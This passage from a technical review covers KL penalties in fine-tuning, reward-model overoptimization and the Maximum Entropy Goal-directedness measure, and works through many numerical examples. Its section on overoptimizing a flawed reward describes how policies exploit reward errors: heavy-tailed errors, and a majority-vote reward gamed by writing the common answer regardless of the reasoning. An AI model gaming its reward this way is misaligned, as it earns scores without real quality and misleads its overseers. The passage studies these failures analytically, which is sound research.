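| 100% | 3.00 | infinite |

In the digit experiment, KL divergence in the penalty's direction predicted forgetting almost as well as KL divergence in the opposite direction, explaining 93% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about reinforcement learning also concerns the penalty's direction, so it doesn't directly explain why the opposite direction predicts forgetting.

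Chen and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning forgets less, but their evidence for the divergence as a predictor is weaker. Across models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and the loss on other tasks was 0.52. More divergence did not always mean more forgetting, as some of their runs show:

| Model and task | Training method | KL(π0‖π) | Loss on other tasks (percentage points) |
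|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Imitating its own correct responses | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Imitating its own correct responses | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | Imitating a larger model | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The last model moved furthest on its own task and got slightly better on the others. Pooling different tasks probably weakens the correlation, since a divergence summed over tokens depends on response length. But the order is also reversed within the same model and task in the first four rows, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

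Both groups attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on responses that the current model generates. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models also forgot little under supervised fine-tuning when they generated new training responses at the start of each pass through the data. This kind of training often keeps the divergence small. The digit experiment suggests that a small divergence can reduce forgetting directly, but divergence is not a reliable measure of how much a particular language model has forgotten.

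### Overoptimizing a flawed reward

The penalty is also supposed to limit reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, its gain was approximately

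d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants, with β unrelated to the rationality parameter. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, best-of-N sampling does best at 6.25 nats and has lost its entire gain by 25 nats. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score at a given divergence. In this experiment the penalty acted much like stopping earlier.

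Korbak and colleagues mention that reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and say that the Bayesian view had yet to explain this. The soft-optimal formula gives this relation if rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the reference distribution by exp(r/λ) and normalizing then raises the mean reward by σ²/λ and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²) nats, so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This is the largest gain possible at each divergence, but the formula doesn't explain why a training run should follow that curve.

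If the measured reward is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the same calculation shows that half of every gain in measured reward is a gain in true quality, however far the policy moves. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from a different kind of error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. It proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high measured reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with almost no improvement in true quality. The table shows the effect of shifting a little probability to responses with extreme errors when the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x². The last column gives the largest gain possible at the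 same divergence if the reward had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Errors the policy seeks | Their share under the reference | Their share under the policy | KL (nats) | Gain in measured reward | Largest gain with normal rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | One in a million | 1% | 0.082 | At least about 10 | 0.41 |
| Above 1,000,000 | One in a trillion | 0.01% | 0.0017 | At least about 100 | 0.06 |

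The second policy gains ten times as much as the first and stays much closer to the reference. No positive λ prevents this, because the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference is infinite. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so their theorem describes a possible failure that they did not observe.

A bounded reward rules out this failure, but a large change in the model's behaviour can still produce only a small divergence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known answers, where a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the model's other responses. If the most common answer appears 30% of the time, always writing it adds −ln 0.3 = 1.20 nats to the divergence and earns the full reward, whatever reasoning comes before it. Changing 200 tokens of reasoning by 0.05 nats each would add 10 nats. The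 penalty therefore favours changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone, even if the two no longer agree.

Later work has changed the reference during training to reduce reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of letting the policy move gradually further from the original model. One periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. The other keeps the original reference and lowers λ to λ/2, λ/3 and so on. If every stage reached its optimum, both would produce the same policies. In practice, lowering λ worked better than keeping it fixed, and replacing the reference worked better still. The paper attributes this to each new reference holding the policy near responses that the reward model judged well in the previous stage, which a weaker penalty toward the original model does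 not do.

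## Can the information cost of a policy be read as its degree of goal-directedness?

The KL divergence counts every departure from the reference, whether or not it raises the reward. When the language model in the three-response example stopped giving one of its two correct answers, its divergence rose by 0.511 nats but its reward stayed the same. To read the information cost as a degree of goal-directedness, we must separate the part that serves a goal from the rest. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues introduced with the mouse and the cheese, lets us do this because it uses the same units and the same soft-optimal policies.

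### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues quantify this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a utility function U (here, the reward) than by assuming that it acts uniformly at random.

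The first prediction can't assume that the system pursues U well, or only perfect agents would count as goal-directed. So for each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, they take the policy with the highest entropy that reaches exactly that level. It has the given amount of success and is otherwise as random as possible. In a Markov decision process, these are the soft-optimal policies π_β with a uniform reference, where the rationality parameter β = 1/λ runs from minus infinity to infinity. With n actions available at every step,

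MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( ln π_β(a_t|s_t) − ln(1/n) ) ].

For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has β = ln 2. It gives the mouse's actual moves an average log probability of −0.500, compared with −0.693 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.193 nats. A perfect mouse has a MEG of 0.693 nats, because the best prediction assigns probability 1 to each of its moves.

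MEG is zero for a uniformly random policy, and for every policy if the actions can't affect the utility. With n actions, it is at most ln n per step, and it reaches this limit when the policy is the only optimal one. If several policies are optimal, the maximum is lower. Suppose two of four actions are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. A policy that always takes the first action has a MEG of ln 2 = 0.693, half the limit of ln 4 = 1.386, because a random choice would do as well half the time.

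Adding a constant to the utilities or rescaling them doesn't change MEG. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which MEG adapts, doesn't have this property if we plug in a known utility function, because it then fixes β at one. For the perfect mouse, the average log probability would be −0.127 with utilities of +1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of +2 and −2. The mouse would look more goal-directed only because we wrote its utilities in larger numbers. MEG fits β separately for each utility function, so doubling the utilities halves β.

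Multiplying the utility function by a negative number also leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG for cheese as one that always finds it, although β is minus infinity for the first mouse and infinity for the second. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Anyone who prefers a signed measure can make MEG negative for policies that do worse than random.

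### Finding the best prediction

The algorithm for MEG adjusts β by gradient ascent on the predictive score. At each iteration, it computes π_β for the current β by applying soft Bellman backups from the last time step to the first. It then raises β if the observed policy has higher expected utility than π_β, and lowers β if the observed policy has lower expected utility. The difference between the two expected utilities equals the slope of the score with respect to β. The score is concave in β, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

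For the mouse, π_β has an expected utility of tanh β, and the mouse gets 0.6. Starting from zero with a step size of one, β moves to 0.600, then 0.663, then 0.683, and converges to 0.693. With a perfect mouse, β would grow without bound, but the score would approach 0.693 nats.

The calculation needs a way to run π_β in the environment and measure the utility it gets, so recordings of the observed policy are not enough. It doesn't need an explicit causal model of the environment.

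### A point on the value–information frontier

The slope formula leads to a simple link between MEG and the information cost. For a soft-optimal policy with a uniform reference π0,

ln( π_β(a|s) / π0(a|s) ) = β ( Q_β(s,a) − V_β(s) ),

where V_β is the soft value at λ = 1/β and Q_β includes the average soft value of the next state. When we add these terms over an episode and average over the behaviour of π, each next-state value cancels against the value subtracted one step later. Only the utilities and the soft value of the first state are left. Write u for the expected utility of π and F(β) for β times the average soft value of the first state, which is the expected log-partition function. Then

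MEG_U(π) = max_β [ β u − F(β) ].

Gleave and Toyer carry out the same cancellation when they show how to fit a reward to demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The cancellation also works in random environments, as long as the observed transitions follow the environment's true probabilities.

The formula depends on π only through its expected utility u, so two policies with the same expected utility have the same MEG, however differently they behave. At the peak the slope is zero, so the best-fitting π_β also has expected utility u. It therefore has the same MEG as π, and this MEG equals the information cost of π_β. Because soft-optimal policies lie on the value–information frontier, MEG is the smallest information cost, relative to the uniform policy, at which any policy could achieve expected utility u.

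For the mouse, u = 0.6 and F(β) = ln(0.5e^β + 0.5e^(−β)). At β = ln 2 the formula gives 0.416 − 0.223 = 0.193 nats, which matches the 80% entry in the frontier table.

### Splitting the information cost

We can now divide a policy's information cost into two parts. Split the log ratio ln(π/π0) into ln(π_β/π0) + ln(π/π_β), with β at its best-fitting value, and average over the behaviour of π. The first part averages to MEG by definition, and the second is a KL divergence:

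information cost of π = MEG_U(π) + KL(π‖π_β),

with the divergence summed over the episode. The same split comes from rearranging an identity that *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (2025) proves for distributions over whole trajectories. The second part is the same kind of divergence as in the gap identity, except that here we choose β to fit the policy instead of fixing λ in advance.

A divergence can't be negative, so the information cost is an upper bound on MEG. The two are equal only if the policy is soft-optimal for U. A policy that is 0.1 nats from uniform therefore can't have a MEG above 0.1 nats for any utility function, but a policy with a high information cost may have a high or low MEG.

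Take a single choice among four actions, where the first has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The policy takes them with probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. Its information cost is ln 4 minus its entropy, or 1.386 − 0.611 = 0.775 nats. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy also takes the first action 70% of the time, but it divides the rest equally:

| Action | Utility | Policy π | Best-fitting π_β |
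|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The information cost of π_β is 0.446 nats, so this is the MEG of both policies. The remaining 0.330 nats of π's information cost are the divergence of π from π_β, 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1). They come entirely from π's preference for the second action over the third and fourth, which this utility function doesn't explain. The preference could be a habit or reflect a goal that we left out.

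The remainder can also be the whole information cost. Suppose a light at the junction is red or blue with equal probability, regardless of where the cheese is, and a mouse always goes left on red and right on blue. Its information cost is 0.693 nats, the same as the perfect mouse's. The mutual information I(S;A) is also 0.693 nats, because the state includes the colour and the colour determines the movement. But this mouse reaches the cheese only half the time, as it would by choosing at random, so its MEG for cheese is zero.

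The table compares it with other mice. In the fifth row, a bell rings on 60% of trials, and the mouse goes to the cheese if it hears the bell and follows the colour if it doesn't. The last row is the mouse whose cheese is always on the left, from the discussion of learned references. All numbers are in nats.

| Mouse | Information cost | I(S;A) | MEG for cheese | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
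| Always goes to the cheese | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |
| Goes left 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is | 0.193 | 0 | 0 | 0.193 |
| Follows the colour | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Goes to the cheese on the bell, otherwise follows the colour | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Goes left 80% of the time, cheese always on the left | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 | 0 |

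Mutual information is higher than MEG for the mouse that follows the colour and lower for the mouse whose cheese never moves, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on MEG.

The table also shows a weakness of the uniform reference. Every deterministic policy has the same information cost relative to it, ln n nats per step. So once trained policies become deterministic, their information cost can't be used to tell which of them pursue the goal. MEG still distinguishes them, because it depends on the utility they get.

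The split works for any reference policy if we define the soft-optimal policies with the same reference. For a language model whose responses either pass or fail a test, the first part is κ(μ), the smallest divergence from the reference that a policy with the model's success rate can have. If the reference is the pretrained model, this part measures only how much the model's pursuit of the goal has changed since pretraining.

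### When the goal is unknown

An observer often has only a vague idea of what a system might be pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. They define MEG for a class of utility functions as the highest MEG that any function in the class gives. The class can also consist of every utility function that depends only on a chosen set of target variables. MEG ignores scale, so if the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three cases matter: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it or is indifferent.

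A larger class of utility functions can raise MEG and reduce the remainder by the same amount. In the four-action example, adding a utility function that gives the second action 0.9 instead of 0 raises the policy's MEG from 0.446 to about 0.775 nats, nearly its whole information cost. Likewise, adding a utility function that rewards going left on red and right on blue gives the colour-following mouse a MEG of 0.693 nats. Any policy is soft-optimal for some reward, or arbitrarily close to soft-optimal, so an unrestricted class would count the whole information cost as goal-directedness toward the policy's own behaviour.

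A theorem about intermediate goals helps with this choice, because it lets an observer look for evidence of a distant goal in the earlier effects of the agent's actions. If actions can affect a later variable T only through an earlier variable S, then MEG for S is at least as high as MEG for T. The proof defines the utility of each outcome of S as the expected utility of the T that follows it, so every policy has the same expected utility as before. For example, if an agent can affect next week's state of the world only through tomorrow's state of the world, then it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's.

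The algorithm for unknown utilities represents U with a neural network or another differentiable function. At each step it adjusts β as before and also raises U for states that the observed policy visits more often than the currently predicted policy does. With a neural network, this search can stop at a local maximum, in which case the result is a lower bound on MEG for the class.

### The CliffWorld experiments

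MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, and the rest of the top row is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent up one extra square. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-utility version, they searched over functions of the agent's position, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units.

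The first experiment used policies that choose randomly with probability ε and otherwise take the best action. These are some of the results, in nats per episode:

| Share of random choices (ε) | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

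Both measures fall toward zero as the policy becomes more random, as expected, but the large difference between the columns is surprising. Acting randomly a tenth of the time reduces MEG for the environment's reward by about 94% from 37.8 nats, its value with no random choices. The information cost falls much less. If there are four moves and one is best, it drops by 25%, from 1.386 to 1.037 nats per step.

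The link to expected utility may explain this. The observed policy's random choices are spread evenly over the grid, and those near the cliff greatly reduce its expected utility. A soft-optimal policy can achieve the same expected utility with far fewer nats by acting precisely near the cliff and almost at random where mistakes do little harm. Most of the observed policy's precision is therefore counted in the remainder. The network can fit a different utility function, such as one that rewards the squares along the policy's usual route, and such a function can predict most of the moves.

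The second experiment used optimal policies but made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to as many as four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MEG for the environment's reward falls by about half as more policies do well, because doing well is then weaker evidence of a goal. The score does rise again between three squares and four. The other column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. That policy looks strongly goal-directed toward those squares in particular, even if the reward would have been the same elsewhere in the region.

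The first row also shows the limits of the search. The network should be able to represent the environment's reward, at least approximately, so a perfect search would have scored about 37.8 or more. The average was 34.3, with a spread of 2.6 between runs. All these experiments ran on a laptop, and MacDermott and colleagues say that computing MEG in high-dimensional problems may be intractable.

### Effort and ability

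For a given utility function, MEG ranks policies by performance alone. Among policies that do better than the random policy, higher utility always means higher MEG. An agent that tries hard but has poor abilities may therefore score the same as a capable agent that barely tries.

An agent's MEG can depend on how the observer models it. Suppose a mouse always goes to the side where it smells cheese, and the smell is right 80% of the time. If we treat the cheese's location as the state, the mouse goes the right way with probability 0.8, and its MEG is 0.193 nats. If we treat the smell as the state, the same behaviour is the only optimal policy given what the mouse can smell, and its MEG is 0.693 nats. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internal states.

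*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness relative to an agent's capabilities. It compares the agent's performance on block-stacking tasks with what the agent could have achieved by using those capabilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1. By this standard, the mouse with the unreliable nose is fully goal-directed, while a mouse with a perfect nose that reaches the cheese equally often is not. The definition requires separate measurements of the relevant capabilities, and a score above 1 would mean that the evaluators had misjudged them.

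Goal-directedness can also be measured by distance from the best policy rather than from a random one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores agents on grids by the share of their actions that are optimal, the entropy of their choices and their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the optimal policy, which is related to KL but stays finite even when an agent does something the optimal policy never does. Larger grids and more obstacles led to fewer optimal actions and more divergence. MEG could rank agents differently because it adds up over decisions. An agent that makes ten separate two-way choices with 90% accuracy has a total MEG of 3.68 nats, while one that makes twenty with 80% accuracy has 3.85, so the less reliable agent provides slightly more evidence of a goal.

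### Optimization in bits

Before MEG, several people had tried to measure in bits how strongly a system steers the world toward the outcomes it prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all outcomes by preference and asking how likely an undirected process is to do at least as well as the system did. The optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes takes 2 bits, and hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20.

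Yudkowsky connects this to the same idea of Dennett's. Attributing preferences to a system is worthwhile if describing what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens next. The saving must exceed the length of the description of the preferences. MEG does not penalize complicated utility functions, so the observer has to restrict the class.

This measure depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so it can disagree with expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the worst or best outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

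*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines a proposal by John Wentworth that does use the sizes of the utilities. Wentworth turns a utility function u into a probability distribution proportional to 2^u. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the expected number of bits needed to encode outcomes with a code designed for that distribution. But each extra unit of utility saves one bit, so doubling the utilities doubles the number of bits saved. MEG avoids this dependence on scale by refitting β.

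Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which *Optimisation Measures* presents, is closest to MEG. It starts from a default distribution over outcomes, p, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. The optimization is the smallest disturbance of p that would do at least as well as the optimizer did:

min KL(p‖p') over all p' with at least the achieved expected utility.

If the optimizer lowered expected utility below the default's, a matching formula gives a negative score based on the smallest change that would restore it. As with MEG, changes that don't improve expected utility don't add to the score. For the policy with probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0, the smallest sufficient change again leads to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 0.430 nats rather than 0.446 because this KL divergence averages over the default instead of the new distribution.

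For the mouse, with a coin toss as the default, the three measures give the following results in bits:

| Chance of reaching the cheese | MEG | Yudkowsky (average) | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.8 | 0.322 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | infinite |

Yudkowsky's measure assigns half a bit to a mouse that moves at random, because half of its results are lucky. Garrabrant's measure is infinite for the perfect mouse, because the default assigns positive probability to a failure that this mouse never has.

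A larger difference is that MEG compares actions and Garrabrant's measure compares outcomes. Suppose one lever delivers a prize 60% of the time and another 40%, and an agent always pulls the better one. This is the only optimal policy, so the agent's MEG is 0.693 nats, and its choices are strong evidence that it wants the prize. But those choices have little effect on whether it gets one. They raise the chance from 50%, under random choice, to 60%, so Garrabrant's measure is only 0.020 nats.

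### What a measure of optimization has to give up

*Optimisation Measures* also asks which properties such a measure could have. Its first six conditions are:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the measure only slightly.
- Multiplying the utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
- Adding a constant to the utilities doesn't change it.
- It is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
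- It rises whenever expected utility rises.
- If a coin toss decides between two actions, its value is the average of their values. The same holds for any other odds. The post calls this convex-linearity.

The seventh condition is informal. The measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular it should provide information that expected utility does not.

*Optimisation Measures* proves that any measure meeting the first six conditions must be expected utility, measured from a suitable zero in some unit. The sixth condition requires the measure to be an average of scores for individual outcomes. Since the measure rises with expected utility, those scores must rank all lotteries over outcomes in the same order as the utility function does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two functions that rank all lotteries in the same order can differ only by a positive factor and a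 constant. The fourth condition fixes the constant.

One measure of this kind is the gain in expected utility over the default, divided by the difference between the best and worst utilities. The mouse with 80% accuracy scores 0.6/2 = 0.3. The post calls the argument moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven conditions. It is not a strict impossibility result, because the unit could depend on the default and the utilities in some complicated and useful way.

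Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear. A mouse that tosses a coin each morning to decide between moving at random and being 80% accurate reaches the cheese 65% of the time. The measure averages 0.112 nats over the two modes, but its value for this mouse is 0.047. MEG isn't linear either. It averages 0.096 nats over the two modes, but its value for this mouse is 0.046. So neither measure can be broken down into a score for each outcome.

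In a single environment, MEG ranks policies that do better than random in the same order as expected utility. Its size in nats becomes useful when we compare environments. Suppose exactly one action is worth 1, the rest are worth nothing, and a policy always picks the right one. Its gain over chance is 0.5 with two actions and 0.999 with a thousand, so adding actions at most doubles the gain. MEG rises from 0.693 to 6.91 nats, because a policy that always repeats one randomly chosen action has a 1 in 2 chance of being right in the first case and a 1 in 1,000 chance in the second.

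## Where does that reading fail?

To calculate MEG, an observer has to choose a reference policy, a list of actions, a utility function and a set of situations. Each choice can change the score while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

### The reference policy and the list of actions

A policy's KL divergence from the reference grows without limit as the probability the reference assigns to the policy's usual actions approaches zero. MEG also depends on the reference. The table shows MEG in nats, computed with the same reference for the soft-optimal policies, with a minus sign if the mouse does worse than the reference.

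| Reference's chance of going toward the cheese | 80% mouse | Perfect mouse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.223 |
| 99% | −0.429 | 0.010 |

Without the minus sign, these numbers are also the information costs of the two mice. In the last row the less accurate mouse has the higher information cost, but signed MEG ranks the perfect mouse higher in every row. It does so for any reference that never rules out an action. MEG is the maximum over β of βu − F(β), and only F depends on the reference. If a policy beats the reference, the best β is positive, so more utility means a higher score. If it does worse, the best β is negative, and more utility raises the signed score toward zero.

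Observers who disagree about the reference can therefore still agree on which of two policies is more goal-directed in a given task, but expected utility alone gives the same ranking. MEG adds a magnitude in nats, and that magnitude depends on the reference.

A uniform reference also depends on how the observer lists the actions. If the list has two ways of going left, one for each leading paw, and only one way of going right, the uniform policy goes left two thirds of the time. The perfect mouse's MEG is then ln 1.5 = 0.405 nats when the cheese is on the left and ln 3 = 1.099 nats when it is on the right, for an average of 0.752 instead of 0.693.

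Longer episodes raise the score too. A thermostat that makes the one correct on-or-off decision every minute for a day has a MEG of 1,440 × 0.693 = 998 nats, far more than any mouse making a single turn. MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures the evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and that a larger decision problem gives more opportunity to see it. This is a good defence of MEG as a measure of evidence, but it doesn't show that the thermostat is more goal-directed than the mouse. Dividing by the highest possible score causes a different problem. If the perfect mouse first takes ten steps whose direction doesn't matter, its share of the maximum falls from 1 to 1/11.

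There are arguments for several reference policies, but none is clearly the right one. The uniform policy treats all listed actions alike, but it depends on which actions the designer lists. Todorov's passive dynamics avoid this dependence if they describe how a physical system moves when nobody controls it, but a neural network has no comparable uncontrolled behaviour. A learned average of the policy's action distributions minimizes the average KL divergence over a given set of inputs, but the designer still has to choose those inputs. A pretrained model is a natural baseline for measuring change, but it may already favour actions that achieve the goal.

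### A goal for every deterministic policy

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can look for one that fits its behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that the observer can always find such a goal for a deterministic policy if they may also choose what environment the agent believes it is in.

A policy here is defined only by its outward behaviour. At each step it produces an action, perhaps at random, then receives a sensor value and becomes a new policy. This definition is coinductive, meaning that it describes an endless process by what happens next, with no final step to build up from. The policy interacts with a "teleo-environment", which returns sensor values and produces a success signal that the policy can't see. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once.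 The theorem states that a policy is deterministic exactly when some teleo-environment makes it the only optimal policy.

McGregor and his coauthors prove that every deterministic policy has such an environment by constructing one from the policy. The environment sends random sensor values and gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step, as long as the agent has always followed the policy. After the first deviation, success never occurs again. The original policy is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of n failures in a row is (1/4)^n. Any other policy might deviate before it has succeeded. For example, suppose there are two possible sensor values and a policy deviates only on its third action, after one particular pair of values. That pair comes up with probability 1/4, and the first three steps all fail with probability 1/64, so the policy has a 1/256 chance of never succeeding.

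In the other direction, a randomized policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the mixture, so the mixture can't be the only optimum. For example, the 80% mouse is a mixture of a mouse that always goes toward the cheese and one that never does.

Agents with limited memory can be exceptions. Suppose a driver wants to turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether they have already passed an exit. Always turning and never turning both fail. The best memoryless policy turns with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

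A KL penalty extends the problem to randomized policies. If a policy π gives every action positive probability, then π is the only optimum for the reward λ ln(π/π0), where λ is the weight of the penalty and π0 is the reference policy.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) call the theorem a "no-go theorem" in a sense, because one might have hoped to recognize agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They suspect that it is rarely useful to explain a real agent by saying it believes any other behaviour would doom it, but their framework cannot rank such explanations against better ones. Inverse reinforcement learning is more restrictive because it usually treats the environment as known and varies only the goal.

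MEG also holds the environment fixed. As a second restriction, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer exclude the agent's actions from the variables that utility can depend on. If utility can depend only on where the mouse ends up, the colour-following mouse's MEG falls from 0.693 nats to zero, because the mouse ends up on each side half the time, as a random mouse would.

The restriction can also hide real goals. A robot that hears "left" or "right" with equal probability and always obeys has an MEG of zero if utility depends only on its final position, but 0.693 if utility can also depend on the instruction. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction for such agents, but the robot and the mouse are formally identical. We include the spoken word and exclude the colour because we already regard only the word as an instruction.

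With language models, the output text is both the action and most of what anyone can observe. MacDermott and colleagues accept that measuring a model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very informative. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. For example, a table listing a favoured action for each of 40 two-action states takes 40 ln 2 = 27.7 nats to specify. If the agent visits each state once, the table reduces prediction error by at most 27.7 nats, so there is no net gain. A penalty like this would rule out long lists of habits, but it would barely distinguish a short habit such as "left on red, right on blue" from a goal such as "go to the cheese", because the two are about equally short.

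### Avoided goals and easy goals

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has the same MEG for cheese as one that reaches it 80% of the time. This is useful for someone checking whether a system steers toward or away from an outcome, who would want both mice to score highly. But someone who wants to know what the system is trying to achieve also needs the sign. A negative sign may still be misleading if the mouse wants the cheese but the wiring between its nose and its legs is crossed.

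An agent gets a low MEG for an easy goal even if it would work hard to achieve it. Suppose a room has ten doors and all but the tenth lead outside. One person reads the exit signs, and another always takes the first door. Both always get out, so both have a MEG of ln(10/9) = 0.105 nats, and the measure doesn't distinguish them. If only one randomly chosen door leads outside, the person who reads the signs scores ln 10 = 2.303 nats and the other scores zero.

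An optimal policy gets the highest possible score only if no other policy is optimal. One could also object to this, but it is reasonable for a measure of evidence, because an agent is more likely to find an optimal policy by accident when there are many. The score also doesn't jump when a policy falls slightly short of the optimum, as the mouse with 99% accuracy shows.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

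*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard) argues that the answer is no. Several of its examples modify the mouse and cheese example, so we can check them against MEG's definition.

In one example, there is no cheese for the mouse to find, and MEG gives every policy a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that because every strategy is then optimal, the definition counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. They acknowledge the zero score in a footnote, but answer that since zero is also the highest possible score, all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equal only in that none provides evidence of a goal. The example does reveal a different weakness, because a mouse searching hard for cheese that isn't there also scores zero.

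Another example replaces the mouse with a stone that can't move. With only one possible action, MEG is zero again. In a third example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility is the same value u whatever the mouse does, F(β) = βu and MEG is zero, even if the model includes a causal path from the actions to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard, however, think the result depends on what it means to affect the utility. MacDermott and colleagues' proposition about causal influence covers only models without such a path, so it might not apply here.

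The objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that eats a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or not to be hungry. MEG tends to be higher for the narrowest description that the behaviour satisfies, because fewer policies satisfy it by chance. In CliffWorld, when the goal region had several squares, the policy was optimal for the broad goal, but MEG was higher for a narrower one.

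In another example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each chooses while observing the other's choice. The causal graph then contains a cycle, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the standard remedies from game theory soon require too much computation. An observer can avoid the cycle by ordering the choices and treating the second mouse as part of the environment, but the score then applies to the first mouse only when it is paired with that particular second mouse.

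Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, but these did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since sorting points into two classes is a poor proxy for pursuing a goal. Running each network on data from both tasks would probably show which one it had learned.

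They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, and they accept that such scores can still be useful. Two observers who agree on the environment, the reference and the utility function will calculate the same MEG. The disagreement is over whether anything about the system itself determines those choices.

### Goals that coincide

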